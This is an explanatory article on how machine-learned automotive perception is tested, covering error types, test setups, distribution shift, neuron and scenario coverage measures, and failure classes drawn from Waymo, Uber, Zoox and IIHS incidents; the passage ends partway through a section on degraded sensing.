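# Testing machine-learned automotive perception for distribution shift, missed rare objects and related failures

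## Perception software, its tests and why learned components fail differently

Automotive perception is the part of a driver-assistance or automated-driving system that detects nearby road users, lanes, signs and obstacles, and works out where the road users are and how they are moving. The perception stack consists of sensors (cameras, radars and lidars) and the software that turns their raw data into a description of the car's surroundings. Lidars measure distance with laser pulses. Nearly all perception software now contains machine-learned models. Training fits a model's parameters to large numbers of labelled examples, so engineers do not write the rules it uses to distinguish a pedestrian from a post.

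Manufacturers test the stack with a test harness, equipment that feeds it chosen inputs, compares its outputs with a reference and records pass or fail. However, a learned model can score well on a conventional test set and then miss a pedestrian in fog or a kind of object that was absent from its training images.

### One pedestrian, from sensor to planner

Suppose that a woman in a dark coat steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The car will reach her in a little over two seconds. The camera records her as a small patch of pixels, the lidar as a scatter of points. A detector, usually a neural network, searches each frame and puts out a box around every object it finds, with a class label and a confidence value. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame, so that a run of separate detections becomes one person with a speed and a direction. The result goes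 into the world model, a list of objects with their positions, velocities and classes. The planner, which chooses the car's path and speed, works from this list and not from the images. (Some newer designs train a single network from sensor data to driving commands, in which case there may be no such list to score.)

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) distinguishes existence, classification and state errors in a world model. An existence error occurs when the world model omits a pedestrian who is there (a false negative) or includes one who is not (a false positive). A classification error gives a pedestrian the wrong label, such as cyclist. A state error gives a pedestrian the wrong position or speed.

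These errors can enter at several points. The pedestrian's coat may blend into a hedge, keeping the detector's confidence below the threshold for reporting her. Or the detector may find her for only two frames, and the tracker may discard the detection as noise. Labelling her a cyclist does the most harm if the planner is less cautious around cyclists than around pedestrians. A slightly misaligned camera shifts her estimated position and everyone else's.

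Whether an error counts as a missed object or a misplaced one depends partly on convention. A test harness matches a reported object to a real one only if the two are close enough; Hoss and colleagues give 2 metres as the limit in one public dataset. Under that rule, a report 2.5 metres from a pedestrian's true position counts as two errors, a missed pedestrian and a false detection. A report 1.9 metres away counts as a detection, although that distance can separate the pavement from the car's path.

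*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published in January 2025 by BSI, the British standards body, works through a similar example in which a learned component has to find stop signs and other traffic signs for an automated vehicle on UK roads. Camera images pass through a pre-processing step that can reject unusable frames, then a detector draws boxes around signs and a classifier names the sign in each box. The results update an object database of finite size, which has to merge or discard entries before a decision component acts on them. The developers take their data from about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, all from German roads. They train YOLO, a widely used type of detector, and check it against numerical requirements for missed, false and misplaced signs.

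### The four parts of a test

Hoss and colleagues base their review on a taxonomy by Stellet and co-workers, in which every test has a criterion, a metric, a scenario and a reference. The criterion is the statement about the system that the test should confirm or refute. The metric expresses the criterion as a number, the scenario sets the test conditions, and the reference provides the ideal result.

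For the woman at the kerb, the criterion might be that the stack reports a crossing pedestrian in time for the car to stop. The metric might be the distance at which a stable track of her first appears in the world model. The scenario would fix the street, the darkness, the rain, her coat and both speeds. The reference would give her position at each moment, from a source more accurate than the stack. Public benchmarks for object detection typically supply recordings, labels and metrics, but their only criterion is that a new algorithm should rank above the older ones, which does not establish whether a car can rely on it.

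The reference only approximates the truth and deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. It most often comes from people who label the car's own recordings. If a van hid a child from every sensor, they cannot label her, so the harness never counts her as missed. Satellite positioning equipment in a test pedestrian's backpack can locate the pedestrian to within a few centimetres, but the backpack changes what the sensors detect. A drone overhead avoids most of the occlusion at street level but misses people under trees. The choice of source depends on the question being tested. Labels on the car's own data are suitable for comparing two detectors, but they are weak evidence about where the sensors should sit on the car.

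### Replay, simulation, track and road

In open-loop replay, engineers record raw sensor data once and run each new version of the software on the recording. Every version gets identical input, so the results are comparable, and engineers can test a great many scenes overnight. But the software can't change what the recorded car does. If a new version detects a pedestrian half a second earlier, the car still brakes when it originally did. Replay therefore measures errors in the world model, not their effect on driving. The test is also limited to the sensors and mounting positions of the recording car.

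In closed-loop testing, the perception outputs steer a simulated or real car, and the car's movement changes later inputs. In a simulator, this shows whether a late detection leads to a collision or only to hard braking. The result depends on both perception and the planner, and Hoss and colleagues point out that even a minor planner update would require recalculating perception metrics obtained this way. They also argued in 2021 that real-world tests remained pivotal because simulators struggle to reproduce how sensor hardware interacts with its surroundings.

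On a test track, the sensors and physics are real and engineers choose the scenario, such as a dummy pedestrian on a moving platform. Each scenario takes a lot of effort, and some conditions, such as artificial rain, are still unrealistic. Driving on public roads exposes the system to many different situations with little effort for each, but engineers can't produce a particular one on demand. Both kinds of test are closed-loop when the system under test controls the car. If a human drives while the software runs without influencing the controls, the test is open-loop, even on a real road.

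Road tests can supply data for replay tests. An industry white paper that Hoss and colleagues review recommends re-processing raw field data whenever the perception algorithm changes. This works only if engineers have validated the replay hardware and software.

### Training data as a specification

Conventional vehicle software starts from written requirements, each with a test that checks it. Learned perception cannot be fully specified this way, because a requirement to detect pedestrians needs a definition of a pedestrian, and rules can provide only part of one. Most pedestrians are upright and on two legs, but a rule based on that could miss a man in a wheelchair, a child on a parent's shoulders or somebody carrying a mattress. Engineers therefore define the concept by example. People mark the pedestrians in a large set of images, and the model generalises from them in ways that nobody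 wrote down.

Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, concluded that the training data are the de facto requirements, and asked how anyone could know that such data were complete. By the same reasoning, labelling instructions are requirements too. If they tell labellers to mark a person pushing a bicycle as a cyclist, the model learns to classify such people as cyclists. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), a requirements engineering (RE) study of labelling instructions in automated driving, describes them as still poorly defined.

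Written specifications do exist, but they go out of date. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 specialists, 13 from industry, and reports "semantic drift", in which retraining and new sensors change what the system does faster than anyone updates the documents and acceptance criteria. Interviews cannot show how often this lets a defect through, but they suggest that tests derived only from the documents may check for the behavior of an earlier version of the system.

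Perception can still be partly specified. Hoss and colleagues separate the concept (what counts as a pedestrian) from the performance (how far away, how quickly and with what confidence the stack must report one). Performance requirements can be numerical even if the concept is defined by examples, and a partial definition of the concept still helps to find gaps in the data.

No list of requirements exists that a test harness could work through to make its tests complete. Running a large number of tests cannot replace such a list. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) regards testing every potential real-world situation as infeasible and calls for limited test data that adequately cover the critical inputs.

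Sampling is also less reliable for testing neural networks than for testing ordinary code. In ordinary code, one value from the middle of a range can often represent the whole range, because the same lines handle all of it. A neural network, however, may detect a person in light rain and in heavy rain but miss the same person in moderate rain. Hoss and colleagues cite this brittleness as one reason why sampled scenarios are weak evidence about a whole operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a driving system should work.

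Test data must also stay separate from training data, since a model may have merely fitted the examples it was trained on. Even a separate test set becomes less reliable with reuse, because developers who run it after every change and keep the best-scoring version gradually tune the model to it.

### Distribution shift, and objects outside the training data

Distribution shift occurs when the joint distribution *p(x, y)* of sensor inputs *x* and correct labels *y* differs between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives on the road. The two distributions can differ in several ways, which call for different tests.

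**Changed inputs.** The distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, changes while *p(y | x)*, the correct label for a given input, stays the same. Fog greys the whole image, but the woman in it is still a pedestrian. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Koerner and Günnemann, 2025) describes fog, rain and unfamiliar places as global but consistent changes in the sensor data. A new camera can have the same effect.

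**Changed class frequencies.** Here *p(y)* changes, but each class looks the same as before. The BSI example introduces this shift deliberately by calling for equal numbers of every sign in the training data, although drivers pass many speed limit signs for each rare warning sign. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier correctly flags 95% of stop signs and wrongly flags 1% of other signs. If half of all signs are stop signs, 99% of the signs it flags are stop signs. If only one sign in a thousand is a stop sign, that figure falls to about 9%, even though the model has not changed. Hawkins therefore advises against balancing the verification data in the way that suits training.

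**Changed meaning of labels.** In this case *p(y | x)* itself changes. A red ring around the number 50 means 50 kilometres per hour in Germany and 50 miles per hour in Britain. Hawkins's developers remove German signs that do not apply on UK roads, but such a filter keeps the 50 sign, and the error remains unless other software supplies the unit. Tests can expose this error only if their reference labels come from the country of use, so adding fog to the test images does not help.

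Rare objects are a related problem, and they can be known or unknown. A warning sign for one species of wild animal is a rare known object because the label set has a class for it and the training data contain a few examples. In the BSI example, the developers merge these small classes into one, which evens out the counts, though each individual sign remains rare. An unknown object has no class and no examples. This matters in testing because the harness compares the detector's output with reference labels. It records a false negative when the detector misses a labelled wildlife sign, but if the labellers had no category for a mattress on the carriageway and left it unmarked, missing it does not lower the detector's score.

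### What the standards require

Four documents set most of the expectations for perception tests, and none of them prescribes a full procedure. (A UN regulation on automated lane keeping is more specific on one point: testers should place small targets such as pedestrians near the edges of the required field of view.)

ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers functional safety, meaning hazards caused by malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a coding error. It relies on developers being able to specify every function and verify it against the specification. This works better for the code around a learned model than for the model itself. The 2018 edition is current. A draft for the next one, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), went to a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026, and its scope still excludes the nominal performance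 of electronic systems. It therefore does not cover a camera system that works as built but misses a pedestrian at the kerb.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers that case. It deals with functional insufficiencies, which are limits in the specification or performance of a system that has no fault in the ISO 26262 sense. A triggering condition is a circumstance in which such a limit leads to hazardous behaviour. In an example from ISO (2022), automatic emergency braking mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The insufficiency is the poor classification, and the triggering condition is whatever in the scene caused the mistake.

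The standard classifies scenarios as known or unknown, and as safe or hazardous. Testers can run the known hazardous scenarios and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios through long drives or varied simulation, then estimate the risk from those they did not find. A second edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026), was a working draft in July 2026.

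ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI components. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is more provisional than a full standard. This one concentrates on how a project should argue that its AI is safe. It gives no detailed product requirements because ISO considers the applications too varied and the technology too fast-moving. Its testing rules, which Hawkins lists, are still fairly concrete. Developers must test components that can run alone, and then the integrated system. Every component test case needs pass/fail criteria, and the cases together must adequately verify the safety requirements within the specified input space. ISO already marks the document for revision. On 7 October 2026 it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), on definitions, and *Part 2* (2026), on general requirements, as the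 start of a multi-part standard.

UL 4600, an American standard, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Hoss and colleagues examined an early voting version and report that it required at least false-negative and false-positive rates to support a claim of acceptable perception performance, with other metrics optional. The latest edition is the third, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). According to its scope, the requirements are necessary but may not be sufficient for an acceptable safety case.

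## What coverage measures record and which failures they miss

A coverage measure is the proportion of a defined set that the tests have exercised. The set might contain lines of code, neurons, weather conditions or arrangements of traffic. Nobody can list every requirement for learned perception, so coverage is an attractive substitute for a complete list. Its value depends on how closely the set matches the ways a detector fails, and for several popular measures the match is weak.

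### Code coverage

For ordinary software, the simplest measure is statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that run at least once during testing. Suppose a braking program has separate instructions for speeds above 100 km/h, and no test exceeds that speed. Statement coverage then stays below 100%, and the coverage report lists the lines that never ran.

Neural network code has hardly any such branches. For each layer, it multiplies the inputs by stored weights, adds the products, applies a simple function to each sum and passes the results on. It runs the same steps for a pedestrian in fog as for an empty car park. A single image is therefore enough to run every line, even before training, when the weights are random numbers. Retraining changes the weights, and so changes which pedestrians the network detects, but it doesn't change the code. Full statement coverage is therefore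 almost no evidence of what the network has learned.

Statement coverage is still useful for the hand-written software around the model. In Hawkins's traffic-sign example, if no test fills the object database, the code that discards entries never runs, and statement coverage shows that it was not tested.

### Counting neurons

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage in 2017, together with a testing tool called DeepXplore. A neuron is one of the network's small computing units, and its output, or activation, is a number. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold *t* for at least one test input:

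NC = (neurons with activation > *t* for some test input) / (all neurons)

The threshold has a large effect on coverage. If one image drives four of a network's six neurons above 0 but only one above 0.75, coverage is 67% at the first threshold and 17% at the second. The network's design also matters, so two equally good models can get very different scores from the same tests. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, by Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, compares two common activation functions. The sigmoid function always gives a positive number, so with a threshold of zero a single image yields nearly 100% coverage. The tanh function gives values between −1 and 1, and coverage is much lower.

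K-multisection neuron coverage is a finer version. Testers run the training data through the network to find each neuron's usual range, divide that range into *k* sections and count the sections that the tests reach:

KMNC = (sections reached, summed over all neurons) / (*k* × number of neurons)

Surprise coverage compares whole patterns of activation. Each test input gets a surprise value, which is larger the further its activations lie from those of the training data. Testers choose an upper limit *U*, divide the range from 0 to *U* into *m* equal buckets, and calculate

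SC = (buckets containing at least one test input) / *m*

A high score requires both familiar and strange inputs. However, testers choose the limit *U*, and an input can be strange to the network but irrelevant to driving.

### Does raising neuron coverage find more defects?

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They began with suites of 100 images and two standard attack algorithms, which make small changes to an image so that a network gets it wrong. They gave the algorithms a second goal, to spread activation evenly across a layer, which raises neuron coverage. By varying the weight of this goal and other settings, they produced 2,095 suites for eight networks. Four networks read handwritten digits, two classified small photographs and two predicted steering angles from a car's front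 camera. The researchers measured defects found as the share of altered images that a network got wrong.

Testing eight networks with two attacks and four thresholds gave 64 results. Only two showed a strong positive correlation (0.7 or more) between coverage and defects, and both came from the same digit-recognition network under the same attack. The correlation was negative in 33 results. Neither steering network showed a strong correlation in either direction.

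Raising coverage also usually made the images less natural, and it could skew the test suite towards one class. In one experiment with digits, the algorithm raised coverage by about 40%, and the network then labelled 45% of the images as an 8, although the original images contained equal numbers of every digit.

The design probably exaggerates the harm. An attack that must also even out activations has less freedom to cause errors, and the average success rate fell from 65% without this second goal to 35% at its highest weight. Some of the negative correlations may reflect this conflict. The defects were also deliberate attacks, which poorly represent fog or an unfamiliar vehicle. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the target of test generation, though they do not call it useless. Their check of two earlier coverage-guided tools, DeepXplore and DeepTest, supports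 the warning, because many of the driving scenes they produced had turned completely white but kept their original steering labels.

Surprise coverage has been somewhat better at finding failures. Byun and colleagues used several measures to pick tests from a large pool, adding a test only if it increased coverage. For handwritten digits, 15% to 27% of the tests picked by surprise coverage made the network fail, compared with about 11% of tests picked at random. The gain was smaller for photographs, and there was no gain for one network. Measures based purely on network structure, such as neuron coverage, did not meaningfully beat random selection on either kind of image.

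### The layer-wise reply, and a number that falls

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), who defend coverage as a general approach, agree in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* that existing neuron measures correlate poorly with test suite quality. They attribute this to treating neurons like program statements. A neuron below the activation threshold still contributes to the output, unlike a statement that does not run. Neurons in a layer also vary together, so counting them individually discards information.

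Their replacement, called NLC (for neural coverage), describes how the activations of each layer spread out. For a layer *l* with *m_l* neurons, it adds up the absolute covariances of all pairs of neurons (covariance measures how strongly two quantities vary together), divides by the number of pairs, and then sums over the layers:

NLC = Σ_*l* (1 / *m_l*²) Σ_*i* Σ_*j* |cov(*n_i*, *n_j*)|

For a network with one neuron, NLC is the variance of that neuron's activation. Yuan and colleagues found that NLC could distinguish varied test suites from repetitive ones. A set of 17,500 film reviews scored about 1,280, while a set ten times as large, made by shuffling the words of 100 reviews, scored 133. They also report that a test generator guided by NLC found more errors, and more varied ones.

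*Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) objects that NLC is not a coverage measure, because adding tests can lower it. If a neuron has activations of +10 and −10 on two test inputs, the mean is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100) / 2 = 100. Adding two inputs with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5.

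Yuan and colleagues anticipated this problem and update the value only when it rises, so adding the inputs at ±5 would leave it at 100. But the score then depends on the order of the tests. If the inputs at ±5 come first, the value starts at 25 and rises only to 62.5 when the inputs at ±10 are added, even though the four tests are the same.

The effect is smaller in real networks but still measurable. Kim and colleagues ran the same images through three networks in 20 random orders. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the lowest score for each network was 7.5% to 10.4% below the highest. They also found that a network's last layer supplied over 89% of the total in every case, although the measure is meant to describe all layers. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

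Kim and colleagues also dispute what a good measure should reward. Yuan and colleagues expected a sound measure to rank an ordinary test set above a set of slightly perturbed images that the network still classified as before. Kim and colleagues made 101 deliberately faulty versions of an image classifier and found that this ranking did not hold, since the ordinary test set exposed 44 of them and the perturbed images exposed 46. They see some use for NLC in guiding a test generator, and they call that part of the original study properly designed. For a team deciding whether its existing tests are adequate, the objections seem to me decisive, because a score that depends on test order and has no upper limit cannot serve as an acceptance criterion.

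### Coverage of conditions

ODD coverage is the share of the conditions listed in the operational design domain that the tests include. It does not depend on the network, so it survives retraining, and engineers can read the result. Hawkins's sign detector has to work across six features of its surroundings:

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
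| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration of the sign | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

Three features have four levels and three have three, which makes 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations. Four tests can include every level at least once, but they leave most interactions untried. Combinatorial coverage measures how many of those interactions the tests include. Pairwise coverage, for example, is the share of all possible pairs of levels from different features, such as high fog with a dark scene, that appear together in at least one test. The table contains 183 such pairs, and each test includes 15 of them.

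Covering every pair takes at least 16 tests, because rain and fog alone form 4 × 4 = 16 pairs and one test can contain only one of them. Covering every triple takes at least 64, because rain, fog and glare form 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 triples. These are lower limits, and an actual suite may need a few more. Both numbers are far below 1,728, but relying on these smaller suites assumes that failures arise from one, two or three features at a time. According to Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, most coverage arguments for automated driving are based on single factors or interactions of two or three.

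Pairwise coverage may miss failures that depend on three features interacting. The especially hard cases that experts added to Hawkins's verification data included fog combined with an obscured sign in low light. Fog, obscuration and ambient light have 36 possible combinations. A suite of 16 tests can include at most 16 of these, so even with full pairwise coverage it may omit the one that worried the experts.

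The coverage percentage also depends on which combinations are counted. Hawkins requires data for each viable combination, so someone must decide which ones are viable. Oncoming headlights cause glare in the dark, but a developer who thinks only of glare from the sun might exclude every combination of glare with darkness. That would remove 432 of the 1,728 combinations and raise the coverage percentage without any new tests.

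### What a full table leaves out

Tests can include all 1,728 combinations without ever covering snow, dirt on the lens or different distances to the sign, because the table has no rows for them. Distance is a serious omission because the detector must find stop signs up to 80 metres away, and a distant sign occupies few pixels. Adding a row with four distances would bring the total to 6,912 combinations, and each further row would multiply it again.

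Object types can be missing in the same way. Since Hawkins's developers merged the rare wildlife signs into one class, a single deer sign makes the class count as present, even if the data contain none of the others. An object that nobody thought of does not appear as a gap, because no cell was defined for it. Proma and Alexander (2023) give the example of a delivery robot that meets two people carrying a pane of glass. The robot detects both people but mistakes the glass for open space and tries to drive between them. Tests derived from the system's own components might never include this case, and Proma and Alexander propose measuring coverage of external situations instead, though they consider the evidence for that approach still limited.

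Images within a cell can also vary. Fifty per cent obscuration could mean a branch across the lower half of a stop sign or a sticker over the middle of the word. *Dark* could mean a lit high street or a country lane. *The Need for Dependency Coverage for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) similarly points out that many different situations can occur within one scenario. If a detector fails on 1% of the images that belong in a cell, one test of that cell passes 99% of the time, and ten tests all pass about 90% of the time. The number of samples a combination needs therefore depends on the failure rate that the tests have to rule out.

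Finally, coverage counts inputs, whether or not the outputs were right. A cell counts as covered even if the detector missed the sign, and a poor synthetic image of rain counts the same as a real one.

### Scene graphs

A table of conditions is awkward for traffic because the number of road users keeps changing and their relative positions matter. A scene graph represents the road users and their relative positions directly. Its nodes are entities, such as the car, a pedestrian or a lane, and its edges are relations, such as "in front of" or "on". For the woman stepping off the kerb, the graph might link her to the car's lane and record that she is near and ahead of the car.

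*S3C* (Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, 2024) turns such graphs into a coverage measure. It builds a graph for each image, removes details that the tester considers unimportant, and puts images with the same simplified graph into one class. The tester can then check which classes a dataset contains and whether it includes the arrangements that a test specification calls for. In simulation, the method separated failure-causing inputs better than earlier techniques.

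*SD4AS* (Toledo, 2025), a dissertation that includes this work, describes the comparison, which calculates the share of new failures in testing that fall in classes absent from the training data. A high share suggests that the classes capture something relevant to failure. But a useless scheme that gave every image its own class would score 100%, so the comparison also counts the classes, and fewer is better. This is better evidence than a correlation with attacks, because it connects an identifiable gap in the data to later failures. However, it only concerns gaps in the training data, and failures can also occur in classes that the data contain.

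For perception tests, it is hard to decide how much detail to keep in the graph. Mühlenstädt and Bause record each road user's type, lane, position and speed, and link road users that follow, lead, drive beside or approach one another. They either match the graphs against hand-made patterns of common situations or use a neural network to place similar scenes close together, which reveals clusters and outliers. Because the graphs omit clothing, changing a woman's coat from dark to yellow doesn't change the graph. Testers can add attributes such as clothing or lighting, but this creates many more classes.

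The graph is also harder to build from real images. In a simulator, software can build it from the simulator's record of where everything is. On the road, the graph has to come from human labels or from another perception model, and if that model misses the pedestrian, the coverage measure groups the scene with empty streets. Woodlief and colleagues report shortcomings when they applied the method to open datasets.

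*PhysCov* (Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, 2023) combines sensor readings with the region that the vehicle could physically reach, simplifies the shape of the surroundings in that region and counts the distinct shapes. Across two vehicles and two simulators, coverage had a high positive correlation with the number of crashes found. That is encouraging for tests of complete driving systems, but the measure is less informative about classification, because a bin and a crouching child can have much the same outline.

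### A learned map of the inputs

The measures so far need somebody to choose the features. Byun and colleagues let a second neural network find them. This network, a variational autoencoder, learns to compress each image into *d* numbers and to reconstruct the image from them, so that similar images get similar numbers. Dividing each of the *d* dimensions into *k* ranges gives *k^d* cells, and

coverage = (cells containing at least one test) / *k^d*

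The tester can also work backwards from an empty cell to generate an image. In a demonstration with handwritten digits, Byun and colleagues left out every 2 and 6. The tests reached 34 of 100 cells, and some of the empty cells decoded into 2s and 6s. A tester unaware of the omission could have found it this way.

Their experiment with driving images used seven dimensions. The task was to predict the steering angle under distribution shift, with test images from different circumstances than the training images. Of the tests chosen to fill new cells, 31% to 65% made the network fail, compared with 16% to 17% of tests chosen at random. On handwritten digits, the same method did worse than random selection, with failure rates of 7% to 8% against about 11%. Kim and colleagues cite a related measure, input domain coverage, as correlating strongly with fault detection. These are the most promising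 results for any coverage measure on images, but they depend on the dataset.

Byun and colleagues did better still on the driving images with a simpler method that used no coverage measure. They ranked the pool by how uncertain the network was about each image and took the most uncertain ones. Between 56% and 78% of those tests failed. Uncertainty is the better guide here if the only aim is to collect failures quickly, but it misses images that the network gets wrong with high confidence.

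A learned map is also limited by its training data. If the autoencoder was never trained on an image of an overturned lorry, it will still assign such an image to some cell, perhaps among ordinary lorries or road signs, and that cell may already count as covered.

### Using coverage to find gaps

An empty cell is strong evidence that the tests contain no example of that condition. Hawkins's developers used coverage this way when they counted their images by feature, found too few with heavy rain and added synthetic ones. A filled cell is much less informative, because it shows only that the tests contain at least one example. Even 100% coverage does not show that failures are absent, and estimating how many types of scenario are missing from the library requires separate statistical methods.

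The list of empty cells is therefore more useful for a test harness than the percentage. Engineers should choose the features and levels before they count, and record a reason for every combination they exclude. When a car later fails on the road, they can look up the cell that the failure belongs to. If that cell was empty, the library needs more data. If it already contained tests, the cell is too broad or the table lacks a feature, and more tests of the same kind are unlikely to help.

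## Choosing the failure classes to test for

A table of conditions gives every empty cell equal weight, so engineers need failure classes, which are groups of failures with a common mechanism, to decide which gaps to fill first. Sahu and Carlan take the idea from conventional software testing, where testers name a class of defect, such as division by zero, and then look for inputs that trigger it. They call a test set good if it exposes defects, and adequate only if it exposes defects from every class that engineers have identified as safety-critical. Well-chosen additions to a test set should therefore lower the detector's score at first.

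Recalls and crash investigations are useful sources of failure classes because they describe failures that reached public roads. But manufacturers write the recall filings, and several leave the cause field blank. It is often unclear whether the perception stack missed something or the planner responded badly to correct perception output. A test harness should therefore record both the world model and the planned path in every test.

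### Missed rare obstacles

Between December 2022 and December 2024, Waymo's driverless taxis hit chains, gates and similar barriers 16 times, without injuring anyone. The collisions led to a recall of 1,212 vehicles. Waymo's filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), lists seven collisions that NHTSA had cited and nine that Waymo disclosed later. According to Carrier Management (2024), NHTSA told Waymo that several incidents in its wider inquiry involved clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid.

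A chain is probably hard to detect because it is only a few pixels thick at a distance and the road is visible behind it. Recordings of ordinary driving also contain few chains to learn from. However, detection may not have failed, since Waymo's filing attributed the collisions to how its system either detected the barriers or responded to them.

Waymo knew of the weakness when the inquiry began in May 2024 and was working on updates. Its remedy, released on 7 November 2024, reached the whole fleet by 26 December. The last listed collision happened on 11 December, and the filing does not list which software that car was running. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that NHTSA closed the inquiry in July 2025, citing this recall and an earlier one over a utility pole.

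To test for this class, engineers can put chains and gates across a track or a simulated road and vary their thickness, height, colour and background. The harness should record the car's distance from the chain or gate when a stable obstacle enters the world model and again when the planner begins to brake. If the car detects the obstacle early but brakes late, the fault is probably in the planner.

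### Familiar objects that look unusual

A detector can also miss a common object because of how the object looks. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three small SUVs for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. Each car drove at 40 km/h in the dark toward an adult dummy crossing its path. They varied the street lighting and dressed the dummy in black, white, black with a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints.

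The cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 trials, but the results differed greatly between models. When the dummy wore black, the Mazda CX-5 slowed by 30% without street lighting and by 84% with lighting of 20 lux, the level US guidance recommends at crosswalks. When the dummy wore reflective strips as well, the Mazda did not slow at any light level. The Honda CR-V did not slow for the strips or the jacket, although it slowed for plain black or white clothing under street lights. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one of its 53 trials, and in that trial the dummy wore the strips.

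Such strips help human drivers recognise a moving person. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have broken up the human outline that the braking systems use to detect people. The experiment can't confirm this because it measured the car's speed, not the detector's output. It is good evidence that the failure exists, but it covered only three cars, with at most three trials per condition, so it is weak evidence of how common the failure is. Road workers and emergency crews also wear reflective strips, but on fluorescent material, which the researchers did not test.

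The appropriate paired test changes the person's clothing but keeps their path, the lighting and the car's speed the same. A single standard dummy is not enough. Kidd and Spivey warn that the common specification for test dummies may encourage manufacturers to design their systems too narrowly around it.

### Unstable labels and lost memory

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct what happened between the detection and the impact.

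| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar, like all later labels) | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
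| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. It therefore kept discarding the evidence that she was crossing the road. When it finally predicted a collision, it waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had added out of concern about false alarms. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

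Uber had limited the braking force and how quickly it could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It was about 50 metres from the pedestrian when the label first changed to bicycle, so a correct path prediction at that point would have left room to stop. A test that checked only whether the world model contained an object near her could have passed this run. A better test counts label changes per encounter and checks that the speed and path estimates persist through each one. Engineers can also insert false label changes into recorded tracks to test this part of the software separately. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep the tracking history.

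Even when the labels are correct, a system can lose information about something it no longer detects. On 8 May 2026 a police officer signalled a Waymo car to stop at an intersection, and it stopped. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes how cross-traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that Waymo found its system did not adequately retain the officer's instruction while the officer was hidden, and that Waymo linked no other collision to the problem. The resulting recall in November covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) also describes a second recall of the same cars, over closed freeway lanes. These accounts do not establish whether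 the instruction disappeared from the world model or the planner failed to act on it.

Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, described a similar failure more specifically. In May 2025 an e-scooter rider hit one of its stopped robotaxis and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox attributed this to a possible failure to detect a person lying in certain places right beside a vehicle that is stationary or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second.

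Both incidents suggest tests with controlled gaps in visibility. Engineers can hide a traffic officer for two, ten and thirty seconds, or place a dummy at different points around a stopped car, and check whether the car waits.

### Degraded sensing that goes unnoticed

If fog hides the vehicle ahead, the world model may look the same as it would on an empty road. The car therefore needs a way to detect that its sensors are unreliable.

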